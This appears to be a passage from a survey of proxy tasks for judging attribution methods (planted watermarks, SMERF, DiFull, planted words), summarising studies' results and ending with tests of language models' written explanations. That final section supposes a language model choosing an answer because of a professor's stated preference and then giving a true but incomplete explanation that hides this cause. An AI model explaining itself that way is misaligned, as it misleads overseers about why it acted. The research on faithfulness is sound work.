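where C(200, k) is the number of ways to choose k images from 200. For 170 correct answers, or 85%, this gives about 4%. For 190, or 95%, it gives about one in a billion.

An accuracy of 85% would be weak evidence if the tester had trained many networks, because about four in 100 networks that ignored the watermark could pass by luck. Zhou and colleagues used a much safer margin in their main experiment. They trained 100 networks with r = 0.5, where the limit is 50%, and analysed the 70% that reached above 95% accuracy.

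A network that passes by a wide margin must use the planted feature, because nothing else in the image shows which labels the tester flipped. Its accuracy also gives a minimum for how often it does so. Suppose a network has an expected accuracy of 95% with r = 0.8, and the tester erases every watermark. Its answers now depend only on the original images, so its expected accuracy can't exceed 80%. Erasing the watermarks must have changed at least 15% of its answers. If half the images had a watermark, the answer changed for at least 30% of those images.

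For the other 70%, the check doesn't rule out that the network would have given the same answer from the tissue alone, so a faithful map for one scan could highlight the tissue. With r = 0.5, by the same calculation, at least 45% of all answers depend on the watermark, or 90% of the answers for watermarked images, so the answer key is much more reliable for single images.

The check also doesn't prove that the network uses nothing else. With r = 0.8, the tissue still predicts the label fairly well, and a network may combine it with the watermark. Zhou and colleagues use Shapley values to estimate how much credit the planted feature should get. They divide the network's accuracy, p, between the planted region, M, and the rest of the image, O. Accuracy is 0.5 with neither, p with M alone or with both, and at most r with O alone.

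If M comes first, it adds p − 0.5. If it comes second, it adds at least p − r. The average of these two gains, divided by the total gain of p − 0.5, gives the share of credit for M:

share of M ≥ (2p − r − 0.5) / (2p − 1)

For a perfect network, M should get at least 70% of the credit when r = 0.8 and all of it when r = 0.5. This is only a rough standard for heat maps, because the formula divides accuracy over a whole dataset, while a heat map usually divides the score for one image.

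Even with r = 0.5, a perfectly accurate network can respond slightly to the rest of the image. Suppose its score is 10w + t, where w is 1 with a watermark and −1 without one, and t is a measure of the tissue between −1 and 1. The sign of the score always matches w, so every answer is right, but the score still changes with the tissue. A faithful attribution could therefore give the tissue a little credit. Zhou and colleagues accept that their networks may be "distracted" by other features, but argue that this accounts for at most the 5% of answers that are wrong. That limit applies to answers, not scores, so placing only 95% of the attribution in the right region isn't enough reason to reject a method, though placing 40% there would be a real problem.

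### Scoring the explanation

The effective region of a planted feature is the set of pixels or words that it changes. If R is this region and sᵢ is the attribution of feature i, the score is

Attr%(R) = (sum of |sᵢ| over R) / (sum of |sᵢ| over all features)

In a map of random values, a region's share of the attribution will be about equal to its share of the image. A score of 50% is therefore close to chance if the region covers 40% of the image, but far above chance if it covers 5%. The formula also discards signs, so it can't detect the error when a method finds the watermark but reports that it counted against "cancer".

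Attr% doesn't require a map to highlight the whole region, which is sensible because the network might recognise the watermark from the letter "I" alone. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) uses images of filled or empty circles, squares and triangles on crowded backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* picture books, and its answer key does require the whole shape. The background has no connection with the class, so attribution there is very likely an error. But a network might distinguish a square from a circle by one corner, and a faithful map could then leave out most of the square.

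Some explanations select a set of features instead of scoring each one. For these, Zhou and colleagues use precision, the share of selected features that are in the answer key, and recall, the share of the answer key that the explanation selects. Suppose a review has eight articles that reveal its label, and an explanation selects ten words, six of which are those articles. Its precision is 0.6 and its recall is 0.75. Recall alone is not enough, since an explanation that selected every word would get a perfect score.

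A task can also include decoys, which look like the planted feature but carry no information about the label. In another version of the beer reviews, the articles in one half of each review depend on the label, while those in the other half are all "a" or all "the" at random. If an explanation highlights the articles in both halves equally, it may be responding to the kind of word rather than to what the model uses.

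### When the planted feature is not the only clue

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) placed every bird on a sky and every dog in a bamboo forest, then trained a small network to tell birds from dogs. When they tested it on skies and bamboo forests with no animals, it predicted the animal paired with the background 97% of the time. They concluded that it had learned the spurious connection between animal and background. The ideal explanation map for this task therefore gave all the importance to the background and none to the animal.

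The test without animals shows that the background was enough for the network to answer correctly, but not that the network ignored the animals. The same kind of network reached 94% accuracy on ordinary photographs of the birds and dogs, so the animals were almost as good a clue. Zhou and colleagues checked this by training a model on the same dataset, and it was highly accurate on the backgrounds alone, the animals alone and both together. A map that highlighted a bird could therefore have been correct, but it would have counted as a mistake under the answer key.

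Flipping the labels at random would have solved this problem. About half of the birds would then have the label "dog" and appear in a bamboo forest, and the animal would no longer help the network predict the label.

Other testers plant a feature, then check whether the model uses it. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) proposes such a protocol for text classifiers. As Sarpong and Commey describe it, the tester inserts words that reveal the label, verifies that the trained model uses them, and checks whether the explanation ranks them near the top. This can work without flipped labels. For example, if inserting one of these words often reverses the model's answer, the model must use it. But the rest of the text may still predict the label, so a high rank for some other word isn't necessarily an error.

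#### Comparing two models instead

In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang and Kim (2019) present BAM, a benchmark with three measures that compare attributions without stating exactly how important a feature is. The first checks whether a method gives a feature more importance in a model that depends on it more. The other two compare attributions for different images given to the same model, a network that names scenes. An object pasted into a scene should get less attribution than the part of the scene it covers. Adding pixels that hardly affect the output should hardly change the attribution.

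To compare models, Yang and Kim pasted ten kinds of object, such as dogs and backpacks, into ten kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and cornfields, with 1,000 images for each combination. They trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene. A good explanation method should give the object more importance in the network that names objects than in the one that names scenes.

This comparison is sound because every object appears equally often in every scene, so the scene gives no information about the object. A network that used only the scene would name the object correctly about 10% of the time, but the trained network was right 91.1% of the time. Balancing the combinations has the same effect here as flipping the labels.

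BAM's other comparison between models is weaker. Yang and Kim pasted a dog into every image of some scene classes and trained networks to name the scene. They expected the dog to matter most when it appeared in only one class, the bamboo forest, and least when it appeared in all ten. Zhou and colleagues object that the network can identify the scene perfectly from the background, so it doesn't need to use the dog.

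Yang and Kim checked whether the network used the dog by removing it from the bamboo forest images. Accuracy fell from 97% to 78% for the network trained with dogs only in that class, and from 95% to 93% for the one trained with dogs in all ten classes. This suggests that the first network used the dog for some images, but Zhou and colleagues point out that it was never trained on a bamboo forest without a dog, so some of the errors may come from the unfamiliar input.

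The measurements also don't support a steady decline in the dog's importance. Removing the dog lowered accuracy by 14 to 21 points, in no clear order, when dogs were in one to six classes, and hardly changed it when they were in seven or more. A method could correctly report that the dog mattered about equally in two networks and still lose marks for not ranking them in the expected order.

#### Shapes and missing marks

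The rest of the image can also reveal the planted feature indirectly. For example, cutting a dog out of a photograph leaves a dog-shaped hole in the background. Zhou and colleagues note that a map can appear to highlight only the background when the network is using the dog's outline. They raise the same concern about BAM.

A model can also use the absence of a mark. Suppose positive images have a watermark along the top edge and negative images have one along the bottom. A network could use only the top edge and classify an image as negative when there is no watermark there. For a negative image, a faithful map would then highlight the empty top edge. A tester who accepted only maps that highlight the bottom edge, where the watermark is, would reject this correct map.

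Zhou and colleagues avoid this by scoring the joint effective region, which covers every area that any of the planted features could change. In this example, it includes both edges of every image. If only cancer scans have a watermark, the region on healthy scans includes the place where the watermark would usually be. If the watermark's position varies, as in the bird experiments, the region must include every possible position. A larger region is easier to hit by chance, so a tester should keep the possible positions close together.

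### Models that combine several features

A watermark tests whether a method can find one feature that decides the answer. Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022), in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, built a benchmark called SMERF for models that combine features. Its basic images are 64 pixels square, with a black background and up to three white objects in random places: a letter A or B, a large box and a small box. The letter is the true feature and the boxes are spurious. Kim and colleagues vary the rule that determines the label:

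| Type of reliance on the boxes | Example of a rule | What the map should highlight |
|---|---|---|
| None | The label is 0 for A and 1 for B | The letter |
| Full | The label is 1 if both boxes are present and 0 otherwise | Both boxes, if both are present |
| Conditional | If the small box is present, the label is 1 with the large box and 0 without it. If the small box is absent, the letter decides | The letter if the small box is absent; otherwise whichever boxes are present |

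The letter can be A, B or absent, and each box can be present or absent, which gives twelve combinations of objects. The researchers test each network on new images of every combination that its rule covers. They can also compare its answers on combinations that differ by one object. If adding the letter never changes the answer but adding the small box does, the network is relying on the boxes.

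This check is stronger than overall accuracy, because good results on other kinds of image can't make up for mistakes on one kind. It shows that the network follows the intended rule throughout the task, but not how it calculates the answer internally. Different calculations can give the same answer, as with the two programs that both return max(x1, x2).

SMERF doesn't fully handle missing objects. Under the rule that needs both boxes, an image with only the large box is labeled 0 because the small box is missing. The small box could have been anywhere, so the effective region is practically the whole image. The answer key lists nothing to highlight in this case, and only attribution on the letter counts as a mistake. The images are also very simple, although Kim and colleagues made another version with photographs of baseball stadiums as backgrounds.

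### Cutting connections inside the network

Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, control the network instead of the data. They start from the grid pointing game, an existing test that places several photographs in a grid and measures how much of the positive attribution for a class falls on the photograph of that class. An ordinary network processes the whole grid, so any photograph can affect the score for any class. If two photographs show different breeds of dog, one dog's fur may raise the score for the other breed, and an attribution map that highlights both dogs may be correct.

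Their version, DiFull, processes each photograph separately and gives each its own final classifier. The score for the top-left photograph can't depend on any pixel in the other three, so any attribution to those pixels is wrong by construction, however accurate the network is. Testers can use networks already trained on ordinary photographs. Rao and colleagues also put two photographs of the same class, such as spaniels, in opposite corners. A method that highlights everything resembling a spaniel, whether or not the score depends on it, will highlight both and fail.

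DiFull can only identify pixels that the network did not use, so a map could highlight the wrong part of the correct photograph and still get a perfect score. Some methods also pass automatically, such as the gradient, which is exactly zero for any disconnected pixel.

Rao and colleagues acknowledge that DiFull is artificial and that typical networks don't work this way. They also offer a more natural version, DiPart, which keeps the separate classifiers but lets the network process the whole grid. Pixels near the border of one photograph can then affect the score of its neighbour, so the correct answer is no longer certain.

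### Birds with removable parts

*FunnyBirds* (2023) uses computer-generated birds, so a tester can remove a part such as the tail without leaving a black patch or blur. The dataset has 50,000 training images and 500 test images of 50 invented species. Every complete bird has a beak, wings, feet, eyes and a tail, and the dataset records exactly which pixels belong to each. Removing a part never turns a bird into another valid species, so a change in the model's score doesn't simply mean that the image now shows a different species.

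The parts also match how people describe images, so an explanation that names the beak is easier to understand than one that lists several hundred pixels. But if a species has both a distinctive beak and a distinctive tail, a network could use either or both to identify it. The tester has to find out which parts each network uses by removing them from its inputs, so the answer key has some of the same problems as removal tests, especially when either part is enough by itself.

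### Languages with known rules

For text, a tester can invent a language. Jumelet and Zuidema (2023), in *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models*, trained small networks to recognise strings of symbols that obey a grammar. They used them to test explanations of how features act together, which a separate score for each word can't show. In one language, the first two symbols must match and the rest are random, so "aabcb" is valid and "cabcb" is not. You can't tell whether a string is valid from only one of its first two symbols, so the explanation should report a strong interaction between them.

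Jumelet and Zuidema trained their networks until they were right on every training and test string. They argue that a network can only do this by following the grammar without shortcuts. That is convincing for the language of matching symbols, but a perfect score can still be partly luck. A shortcut that fails on 1 string in 100 will get all of 200 test strings right about 13% of the time.

The argument fails for their second language, which consists of correctly nested round and square brackets, such as "([])". They made invalid strings by changing one bracket into any other bracket, which always leaves at least one type with unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets. A network could therefore classify every string correctly by counting brackets, without tracking which one closes which. The explanation should link each bracket to its partner only if the network has learned the nesting.

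The networks may well have learned to match brackets. With a suitable baseline, some of the explanation methods ranked the matching pairs first almost every time, which would be unlikely if the networks only counted brackets. But a tester can't use this evidence to establish the answer key, because it comes from the methods being tested. Adding invalid strings such as "([)]", which have the right number of each bracket in the wrong order, would remove the counting shortcut.

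### Models built by hand

Jumelet and Zuidema call their trained networks "grey boxes" because the tester has good reason to believe that the networks use certain features, but doesn't know everything they compute. A "glass box" is a model that someone has written by hand and fully understands. *XAI-Units* argues that answer keys from artificial data are trustworthy only with handcrafted models.

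That is too strict, because the accuracy check can prove that a trained network uses a planted feature. Unlike the accuracy check, a handcrafted model can give an exact answer for every input. But it may lack the redundancy and noise that make trained networks hard to explain, so a method that works on it may still fail on a trained network.

Testers can also control how strongly a model depends on a feature. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) introduces 130 object-recognition models built to show 18 kinds of reliance, for example on an object's colour or background. One detects suits but responds more strongly when the wearer is a woman. Each model has a setting for the strength of its reliance, so a tester can find the weakest reliance that a method detects.

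### Checklist for judging a proxy task

- Check that the answer key describes the trained model. If it comes from a data formula or the outline of an object, look for separate evidence that the model uses those features.
- Look for other clues to the label. One way is to train a second network on the new labels without the planted feature. If it does well, the planted feature isn't necessary.
- Compare the model's accuracy with the best possible accuracy without the planted feature. Allow for the number of test examples and the number of models the tester trained.
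- Check the accuracy on each kind of input as well as overall, especially if the test scores explanations of single predictions.
- Make sure the scoring region includes places where a mark could be missing, and any outline that the planted feature leaves behind.
- Don't penalise a map for leaving out part of the planted feature unless the model needs all of it.
- Score a random map and an edge detector too, as Kim and colleagues do. If either does well, the task can't show that a method depends on the model.
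- Compare the planted feature with the ones that matter in the real application. A large watermark says little about a faint one, or about a model that combines several clues. Jumelet and Zuidema regard it as an open problem whether results from small, controlled tasks carry over to large language models.

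## What proxy tasks have found about attribution methods

Between 2019 and 2022, several teams used proxy tasks to test attribution methods on image classifiers and small text models. No method did well on all the tasks, and some methods ranked near the top in one study and near the bottom in another.

### Artefacts in bird photographs

Zhou and colleagues tested heat maps on their bird photographs, using the 70 of their 100 ResNet-34 networks that exceeded 95% accuracy. The networks could reach that accuracy only by relying on the planted artefact, such as a watermark or a blurred edge, which appeared only in images with the positive label. A perfect heat map would place almost 100% of its attribution in the region that the artefact could change, whatever the region's size.

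None of the five methods tested (the gradient, SmoothGrad, GradCAM, LIME and SHAP) did this consistently. SHAP did best, averaging 69% where the region covered 40% of the image. A random map would score 40%, so SHAP got about halfway from random to perfect. Some of the missing 31% may be noise, because the score ignores signs, so many tiny errors across the rest of the image can add up. Even so, a developer who totalled SHAP's attributions would conclude that the bird mattered a good deal, though it hardly mattered.

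The methods were often better at showing that a watermark was present than that it was missing. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the network detects the watermark and gives the negative answer by default when it finds none. LIME can hide a watermark and measure how the output changes, but it can't add one to an image that lacks it. A user may therefore get a reasonable explanation of the network's positive answers and a misleading one of its negative answers.

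Zhou and colleagues also checked whether attributions followed changes in what the networks used. As a network's accuracy rises during training, it must rely more on the artefact, so the artefact's share of the attribution should rise too. That share clearly rose only for SHAP with watermarks. In another 100 networks, they varied how visible the artefacts were, for example by changing the watermark's font size. SHAP attributed more to larger watermarks, but the other combinations of method and artefact showed no consistent trend. No method reliably revealed the faint artefacts, which people are most likely to miss without help.

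In a further 120 networks, they raised the share of original labels they kept, r, from 50% to 100%, which made the birds more useful for classification. By their Shapley calculation, the artefact's minimum share of the credit in a perfectly accurate network should fall from 100% to 50%. SHAP's attribution to watermarks fell as r rose, as expected. The gradient's attribution stayed within the predicted range only for images with the watermark. For the other artefacts, even SHAP, which is designed to approximate Shapley values, showed no such pattern. This is weaker evidence than the results at r = 0.5, because the calculation is only a rough standard for heat maps.

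### Attention and rationale models

For text, Zhou and colleagues trained a recurrent network with attention on beer reviews in which only the articles ("a" or "the") revealed the label. The network was over 97% accurate, so if attention weights were valid attributions, nearly all the attention should have been on the articles. Over 11 training runs, the articles received an average of 10.3% of the attention, compared with their 7.9% share of the words.

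The results were no better when half of each review contained decoys, articles that revealed nothing. When the informative articles were in the first half, they received 15.9% of the attention on average and the decoys received 5.9%. But the standard deviation between runs was 25.7 percentage points, so a developer who trained the network once could have seen almost any pattern. When the informative articles were in the second half, they received 12.0% and the decoys about 12.6%.

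Part of the explanation may be that the attention weights apply to the network's internal state at each word, which also contains information about the surrounding words. The network could therefore detect "the" in a review by attending to the noun that follows it. The weights would then correctly describe the calculation but mislead anyone who read them as measures of each word's importance.

Rationale models did much better. In these models, one part selects some of the words and another classifies the review from those words alone. Zhou and colleagues trained two versions, one with reinforcement learning and one with a smooth approximation of the selection step. They set targets of between 7% and 15% for the share of words to select. Precision and recall were nearly as high as those targets allowed, except for the smooth version at the lowest target, which tended to select the first few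 words of a review.

When the reviews contained decoys, both versions selected almost only articles, but some of these were decoys. The reinforcement-learning version selected decoys while leaving out informative articles. Leaving some out is not necessarily a mistake, because one informative article is enough to reveal the label. Including decoys is more misleading, because a reader will assume the classifier used them.

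### Attribution to things the network ignores

Yang and Kim tested for the opposite error, highlighting something unimportant. In one of their BAM tests, a network classifies scenes, and an object pasted into a scene should get less attribution than the part of the scene it covers. Randomly chosen regions passed about 50% of the time. A faithful method should pass close to 100% of the time, but perhaps not always, because removing the object did not increase the network's confidence for every image.

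The gradient and GradCAM had the fewest false positives among the six heat-map methods. Several of the others, including SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, start from the gradient and add further calculations, which therefore made false positives more common.

Yang and Kim then adjusted the pixels of a dog until adding it to a scene barely changed the network's outputs. They expected the attribution in the dog's region to change by no more than 10%, a limit they chose by looking at the maps. For most methods other than the gradient and GradCAM, the attribution rose by much more than 10% in over 80% of images. Integrated gradients and Guided Backpropagation clearly highlighted the dog.

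Some of those maps may have been correct despite this result. A dog's head might raise the score by 2 while its legs lower it by 2, so the dog as a whole leaves the output unchanged even though the network responds to both parts. Yang and Kim kept only the positive attributions, so a correct map would highlight the head. But someone who saw the map would probably conclude, wrongly, that removing the dog would change the answer.

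GradCAM again did well in BAM's comparison between the object-naming and scene-naming networks. So did TCAV, which scores how much a network depends on a concept chosen by the user. The gradient showed little contrast between the two networks, although it had done well on false positives. A method can get both results if its maps have low values everywhere, because such maps rarely highlight any object, right or wrong.

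### Rules that combine several objects

In the SMERF benchmark, Kim and colleagues tested ten leading methods on small networks that had learned seven known rules about letters and boxes. They scored each attribution map by the share of its attribution that fell on the relevant objects. A perfect map would score 1, and they counted any score above 0.5 as a success, a threshold they describe as lenient.

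For the two rules that depend on a single object, most methods averaged above 0.5, but the gradient, SmoothGrad, Guided Backpropagation and the closely related DeConvNet did not. Only one method, a version of DeepLIFT (which compares each unit's activity with its activity on a baseline input), succeeded on every combination of relevant and irrelevant objects under both rules. All the methods did worse when irrelevant objects were present, even though the network's rule had not changed.

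The other five rules involve more than one object, and every method's average score fell on them. Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation stayed close to 0.5, and GradCAM and DeepSHAP fell further. With one exception, no method succeeded on every combination of objects for any of these rules.

Integrated gradients was one of the best methods by this score, yet it highlighted nearly every object under every rule. A developer who saw only the maps could not have told which rule a network had learned. In some maps, the large box looked like the most important object even though the network wasn't using it.

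The black background probably helped some of these methods. As with the MNIST digits, integrated gradients with a black baseline assigns no attribution to the background, so all of it falls on the white objects. If an image contains only one object, integrated gradients can score 1 even for an untrained network. The gradient does not have this advantage. When Kim and colleagues replaced the black background with photographs of baseball stadiums, every method's worst score was far below 0.5, even for the single-object rules.

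### Wrong labels and spurious backgrounds

*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* tested whether attributions could reveal several kinds of fault. For the network trained on birds against skies and dogs in bamboo forests, Adebayo and colleagues compared each method's maps with ideal ones that highlighted only the background. They measured the match by structural similarity (SSIM), which is 1 for identical maps. Thirteen of the 15 methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70. The other two, both variants of SmoothGrad, scored below 0.08.

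A more relaxed ideal map weighted the background by the attributions that the same method gave it when no animal was present. On this measure, all 15 methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98, and a variant that had scored 0.075 came first, so the result depends heavily on the choice of ideal map. The relaxed version is also a weak test. It mostly checks whether a method treats the background the same way with and without an animal, so an edge detector might do well on it.

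In another experiment, Adebayo and colleagues trained a network with 10% of the training labels flipped. For each mislabelled image, they compared this network's attribution map with the map from a network trained on the correct label. The similarity between the two maps was between 0.73 and 0.99 for every method, so a developer could not have used the maps to find the wrong labels.

The maps may still have been faithful. A network may use the same parts of a bird image whether it has learned to label it "bird" or "dog", and correct maps would then be nearly identical. The network may also have failed to learn many of the wrong labels. If its training accuracy of 93.2% was measured against labels that included the flipped ones, it could have missed up to 68% of the mislabelled images. The experiment gives good reason not to use heat maps to find mislabelled data, but little evidence about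 whether the maps are accurate.

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling dog-breed classifiers. The participants saw each model's predictions and heat maps, and rated how likely they were to recommend it, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The median ratings were:

| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
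| Normal | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Trained on spurious backgrounds | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained with wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The participants rejected the model trained with wrong labels mainly because of its wrong predictions, not its maps. For the model with spurious backgrounds, most noticed that the maps highlighted unexpected parts of the image, but some still recommended it. People can therefore fail to act on a problem even when a map reveals it. The participants could recognise many dog breeds themselves, and might have relied more on the maps in a field they knew nothing about.

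### Known and unknown spurious features

A developer who suspects that a network uses a hospital tag knows where to look on a heat map, but a feature that nobody suspects is much harder to notice. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested both situations in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They used hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, and planted a text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background in the images of one class.

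To check that a network relied on the planted feature, the researchers added the feature to images that the network had assigned to other classes. They called the network spurious if it then switched its answer to that feature's class more than 85% of the time, and normal if it did so less than 10% of the time for each of the three features.

They then produced explanation maps for both kinds of network on tagged images and measured how closely each map matched an ideal map that highlighted only the tag. A good method should score close to 1 for the spurious network and much lower for the normal one.

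| Images | Network | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands | Spurious | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Hands | Normal | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Knees | Spurious | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.76 |
| Knees | Normal | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Dogs | Spurious | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Dogs | Normal | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

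Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the scores for spurious networks that the methods can detect a visible tag, but the scores for normal networks weaken that conclusion. On the dog photographs, the gradient's maps matched the tag-only map slightly better when the network ignored the tag (0.76) than when it relied on it (0.71). A developer who saw the tag highlighted could easily have concluded that it influenced the network's decisions when it did not.

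The similarity measure may exaggerate these false alarms. The ideal map is blank except for the tag, and SSIM scores two blank patches as a perfect match. A sparse map can therefore score well over most of the image, even if it gives the tag little attribution. This may also have raised the scores of Guided Backpropagation, which were the highest for both kinds of network. The gap between the scores for spurious and normal networks is more informative than either score alone, and it never exceeded 0.21.

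All the methods had difficulty detecting the blurred background, even when the tester knew about it. When the user asked about the signals by name, TCAV detected the tag and the stripes but not the blur. Blur is particularly hard to identify with a heat map, which can highlight the background but can't show whether the network is responding to the blur or to what the background contains.

Adebayo and colleagues compared the two networks' maps for images without the planted feature, to imitate a developer who doesn't know about it. They reasoned that similar maps would give the developer no warning. For Guided Backpropagation, the similarity on tagged tasks was between 0.64 and 0.75, which supports their conclusion. For the other three methods it was only 0.32 to 0.42, which is mostly weak similarity by their own guide. But the developer couldn't tell from a difference between the maps that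 a tag was responsible, and an untagged image contains no tag to highlight.

Their study of 200 people is more direct evidence. About half had trained a machine learning model before. Some were told about possible spurious features, and all rated how likely they were to recommend a model on the same scale of 1 to 5. People who saw only the predictions gave the spurious model a median rating of 4. The median was 3 for people who saw SmoothGrad maps, whether or not they had been told about possible spurious features. Only those who used TCAV and had been told about these features rejected the model, with a median of 2.

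The evidence for heat maps is weakest where they would be most valuable, in finding features that nobody suspects. A developer who already suspects a tag can test for it without a heat map.

### Planted words

In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings and colleagues planted meaningless words in film reviews and online comments to create three kinds of shortcut. In the simplest, a single word reveals the label. In the second, the word reveals the label only if a certain other word is also present. In the third, the label depends on the order of two words.

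They trained LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, and BERT models, an early type of transformer. On test reviews with a shortcut, every one of these models was at least 99.7% accurate, while models trained on the original data were right 50% of the time. The score is precision, the share of the planted words that a method ranks at the very top, meaning first for a single-word shortcut and in the top two for a pair. A perfect score is 1. The table covers short film reviews, which average about 20 tokens.

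| Method | LSTM, single word | LSTM, ordered pair | BERT, single word | BERT, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient (length) | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| LIME | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.77 |

On the ordered-pair shortcut, the best method for BERT was the worst for the LSTM, and vice versa. A good result on an easy shortcut also did not guarantee one on a harder shortcut. On the LSTM, gradient times input had perfect precision in every dataset when the shortcut was a single word, but only 0.35 in long film reviews when the shortcut depended on a second word.

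Small details of a method mattered as much as the choice of method. A text model represents each word by a list of numbers, so the gradient for a word is also a list, which the tester must turn into one score. Treating the list as a vector and taking its length gave a precision of 0.99 for single words on BERT, while averaging the numbers gave about 0.4. For a gradient of (3, −3), the length is about 4.2, but the average is 0 because the two numbers cancel. Bastings and colleagues think this explains why another team, using averages, had found only 12 to 13% of single-word shortcuts.

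The baseline also greatly affected integrated gradients. On BERT with the ordered pair, precision was 0.71 with the mask token as the baseline and 0.14 with the padding token, which fills unused space at the end of a text. Increasing the number of steps in the calculation from 100 to 1,000 rarely helped.

The low scores on pairs are less certain than those on single words. Every test review with a shortcut contained both planted words, so a network could get every ordered pair right by using only the first, and its accuracy doesn't prove that it used the second. If an LSTM had learned this simpler rule, a correct explanation would rank only one planted word at the top and might score about 0.5, as the gradient did. Each result also comes from a single training run, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

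In a 2022 summary of *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, the researchers recommend using the length of the gradient to check BERT classifiers for simple word shortcuts. The results support this advice, but not using the method on other kinds of model without a new test. The researchers also advise repeating the test for shortcuts that depend on syntax.

### Where the studies agree

Kim and colleagues found, using boxes and letters, that attribution becomes less reliable as the model's rule gets more complicated. Bastings and colleagues mostly found the same with words. Zhou and colleagues, and Adebayo and colleagues in 2022, also found that the methods are unreliable for features that are hard to see.

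They disagree about which methods are best:

| Method | Yang and Kim: ignoring an irrelevant dog | Kim and colleagues: average for single-object rules | Adebayo and colleagues: highlighting a tag on hand X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | One of the two best | Below 0.5 | 0.65 |
| Guided Backpropagation | Highlighted the dog | Below 0.5 | 0.81, the highest |
| Integrated gradients | Highlighted the dog | Above 0.5 | 0.67 |

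Much of this disagreement comes from what each study measures. Yang and Kim penalise attribution to irrelevant objects, while the tag score rewards attribution to a relevant one, so a method that highlights every sharp edge will do badly on the first and well on the second. The black backgrounds in Kim and colleagues' images also favour integrated gradients. But Bastings and colleagues found that rankings can reverse between models even with the same data and score, so a general ranking of attribution methods would mean little.

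A more recent experiment suggests that the difficulty with missing features also occurs in language models. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, applied SHAP to GPT-2 Small. They scored internal features instead of words. To get these features, they used a sparse autoencoder, which represents a model's internal activity as a combination of features, with only a few active at a time. In pairs of sentences that differed in a known way, SHAP identified inserted sentiment with an AUC of 0.792 out of 1, but deleted sentiment with an AUC of only 0.520, barely better than guessing.

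This result matches what Zhou and colleagues found with watermarks, although the model, data and kind of feature were different. The experiment did not test attribution to input words, and GPT-2 Small is far smaller than current language models.

### Whether the results carry over to natural data

The main objection to proxy tasks is that planted features are too easy to find. A watermark is sharp, stays in a small area and looks much the same in every image. A network trained on real scans might use a faint texture spread across the lung. A method that finds the watermark could miss the texture, so success on the proxy task is weak evidence that the method will work on real scans.

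Yang and Kim accept this but reply that a method that fails an easy test is likely to fail harder ones too. Kim and colleagues argue similarly, calling their scores a rough "optimistic upper bound" on real-world performance. Their results on stadium photographs support this argument, since all the methods did worse when the background was more natural.

The reply is convincing only if the real task is harder in every way that affects the method. The gradient did poorly on an LSTM but was nearly perfect on BERT. A planted feature can also be harder to find than a natural one. Many real shortcuts are easily visible objects, whereas some planted artefacts were slight changes in colour or blur. A failure is therefore good evidence against using a method on the same kind of model with a similar or subtler feature, but weaker evidence about anything else.

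In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) looked for natural shortcuts in an image network. They examined 1,160 of its internal features across 232 classes of ordinary photographs, and asked paid workers whether each feature responded to the main object or to something else. The workers judged 160 of the features spurious, including one that responded to fingers in pictures of sticking plasters. Of the 232 classes, 93 had at least one spurious feature.

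Some of these shortcuts had a large effect on other networks. When Singla and Feizi added noise to the spurious regions in pictures of drakes (male ducks), a standard network's accuracy fell by more than 40%, compared with less than 5% when they added noise to the ducks themselves. Shortcuts that are visible objects in a definite place are therefore a real problem in natural data, and a watermark or a pasted object imitates them fairly well.

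Other natural features have no good counterpart in these proxy tasks. In one photograph, the heat map covered both a cougar and the wires in front of it, so it couldn't show which of them mattered. Singla and Feizi concluded that it was the wires, because changing the image to make the internal feature respond more strongly produced more of them. They also warn that their approach may not work for signals without a location, such as a person's gender or race. A heat map might highlight a face, but it could look the same for a network that recognises gender and one that recognises a smile.

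## Testing the explanations language models write

A heat map gives every feature a score, so a tester can delete the highest-scoring features and see how the output changes. A written explanation, in which a model explains its own answer in ordinary language, has no scores to guide such a test. It can also leave out a cause without stating anything false. Suppose a prompt mentions that a professor favours option B, and a language model picks B for that reason. If the model then explains its choice by saying that copper conducts heat well, the statement is true but omits the professor's opinion, which determined the answer.

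If a language model writes an explanation after answering, the explanation can't have helped to produce the answer. A chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before its final answer, can influence the answer because the model takes the text as input as it continues. But the answer may already be determined before the model writes the chain. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024) therefore separates two properties. Explanatory faithfulness means that the explanation reflects how the model reached its answer. Causal faithfulness also requires the answer to depend on the written reasoning, so it applies only when the reasoning comes first.

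### Inserting a word that changes the answer

*Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues, 2023) proposes two tests. In the first, a counterfactual test, the tester inserts a word into the input and runs the model again. If the answer changes, the word made a difference, so the new explanation should mention it. In the second, the tester rebuilds an input from the reasons in the explanation and checks whether the model gives the same answer. This is close to testing sufficiency, which is whether the stated reasons are enough to produce the answer.

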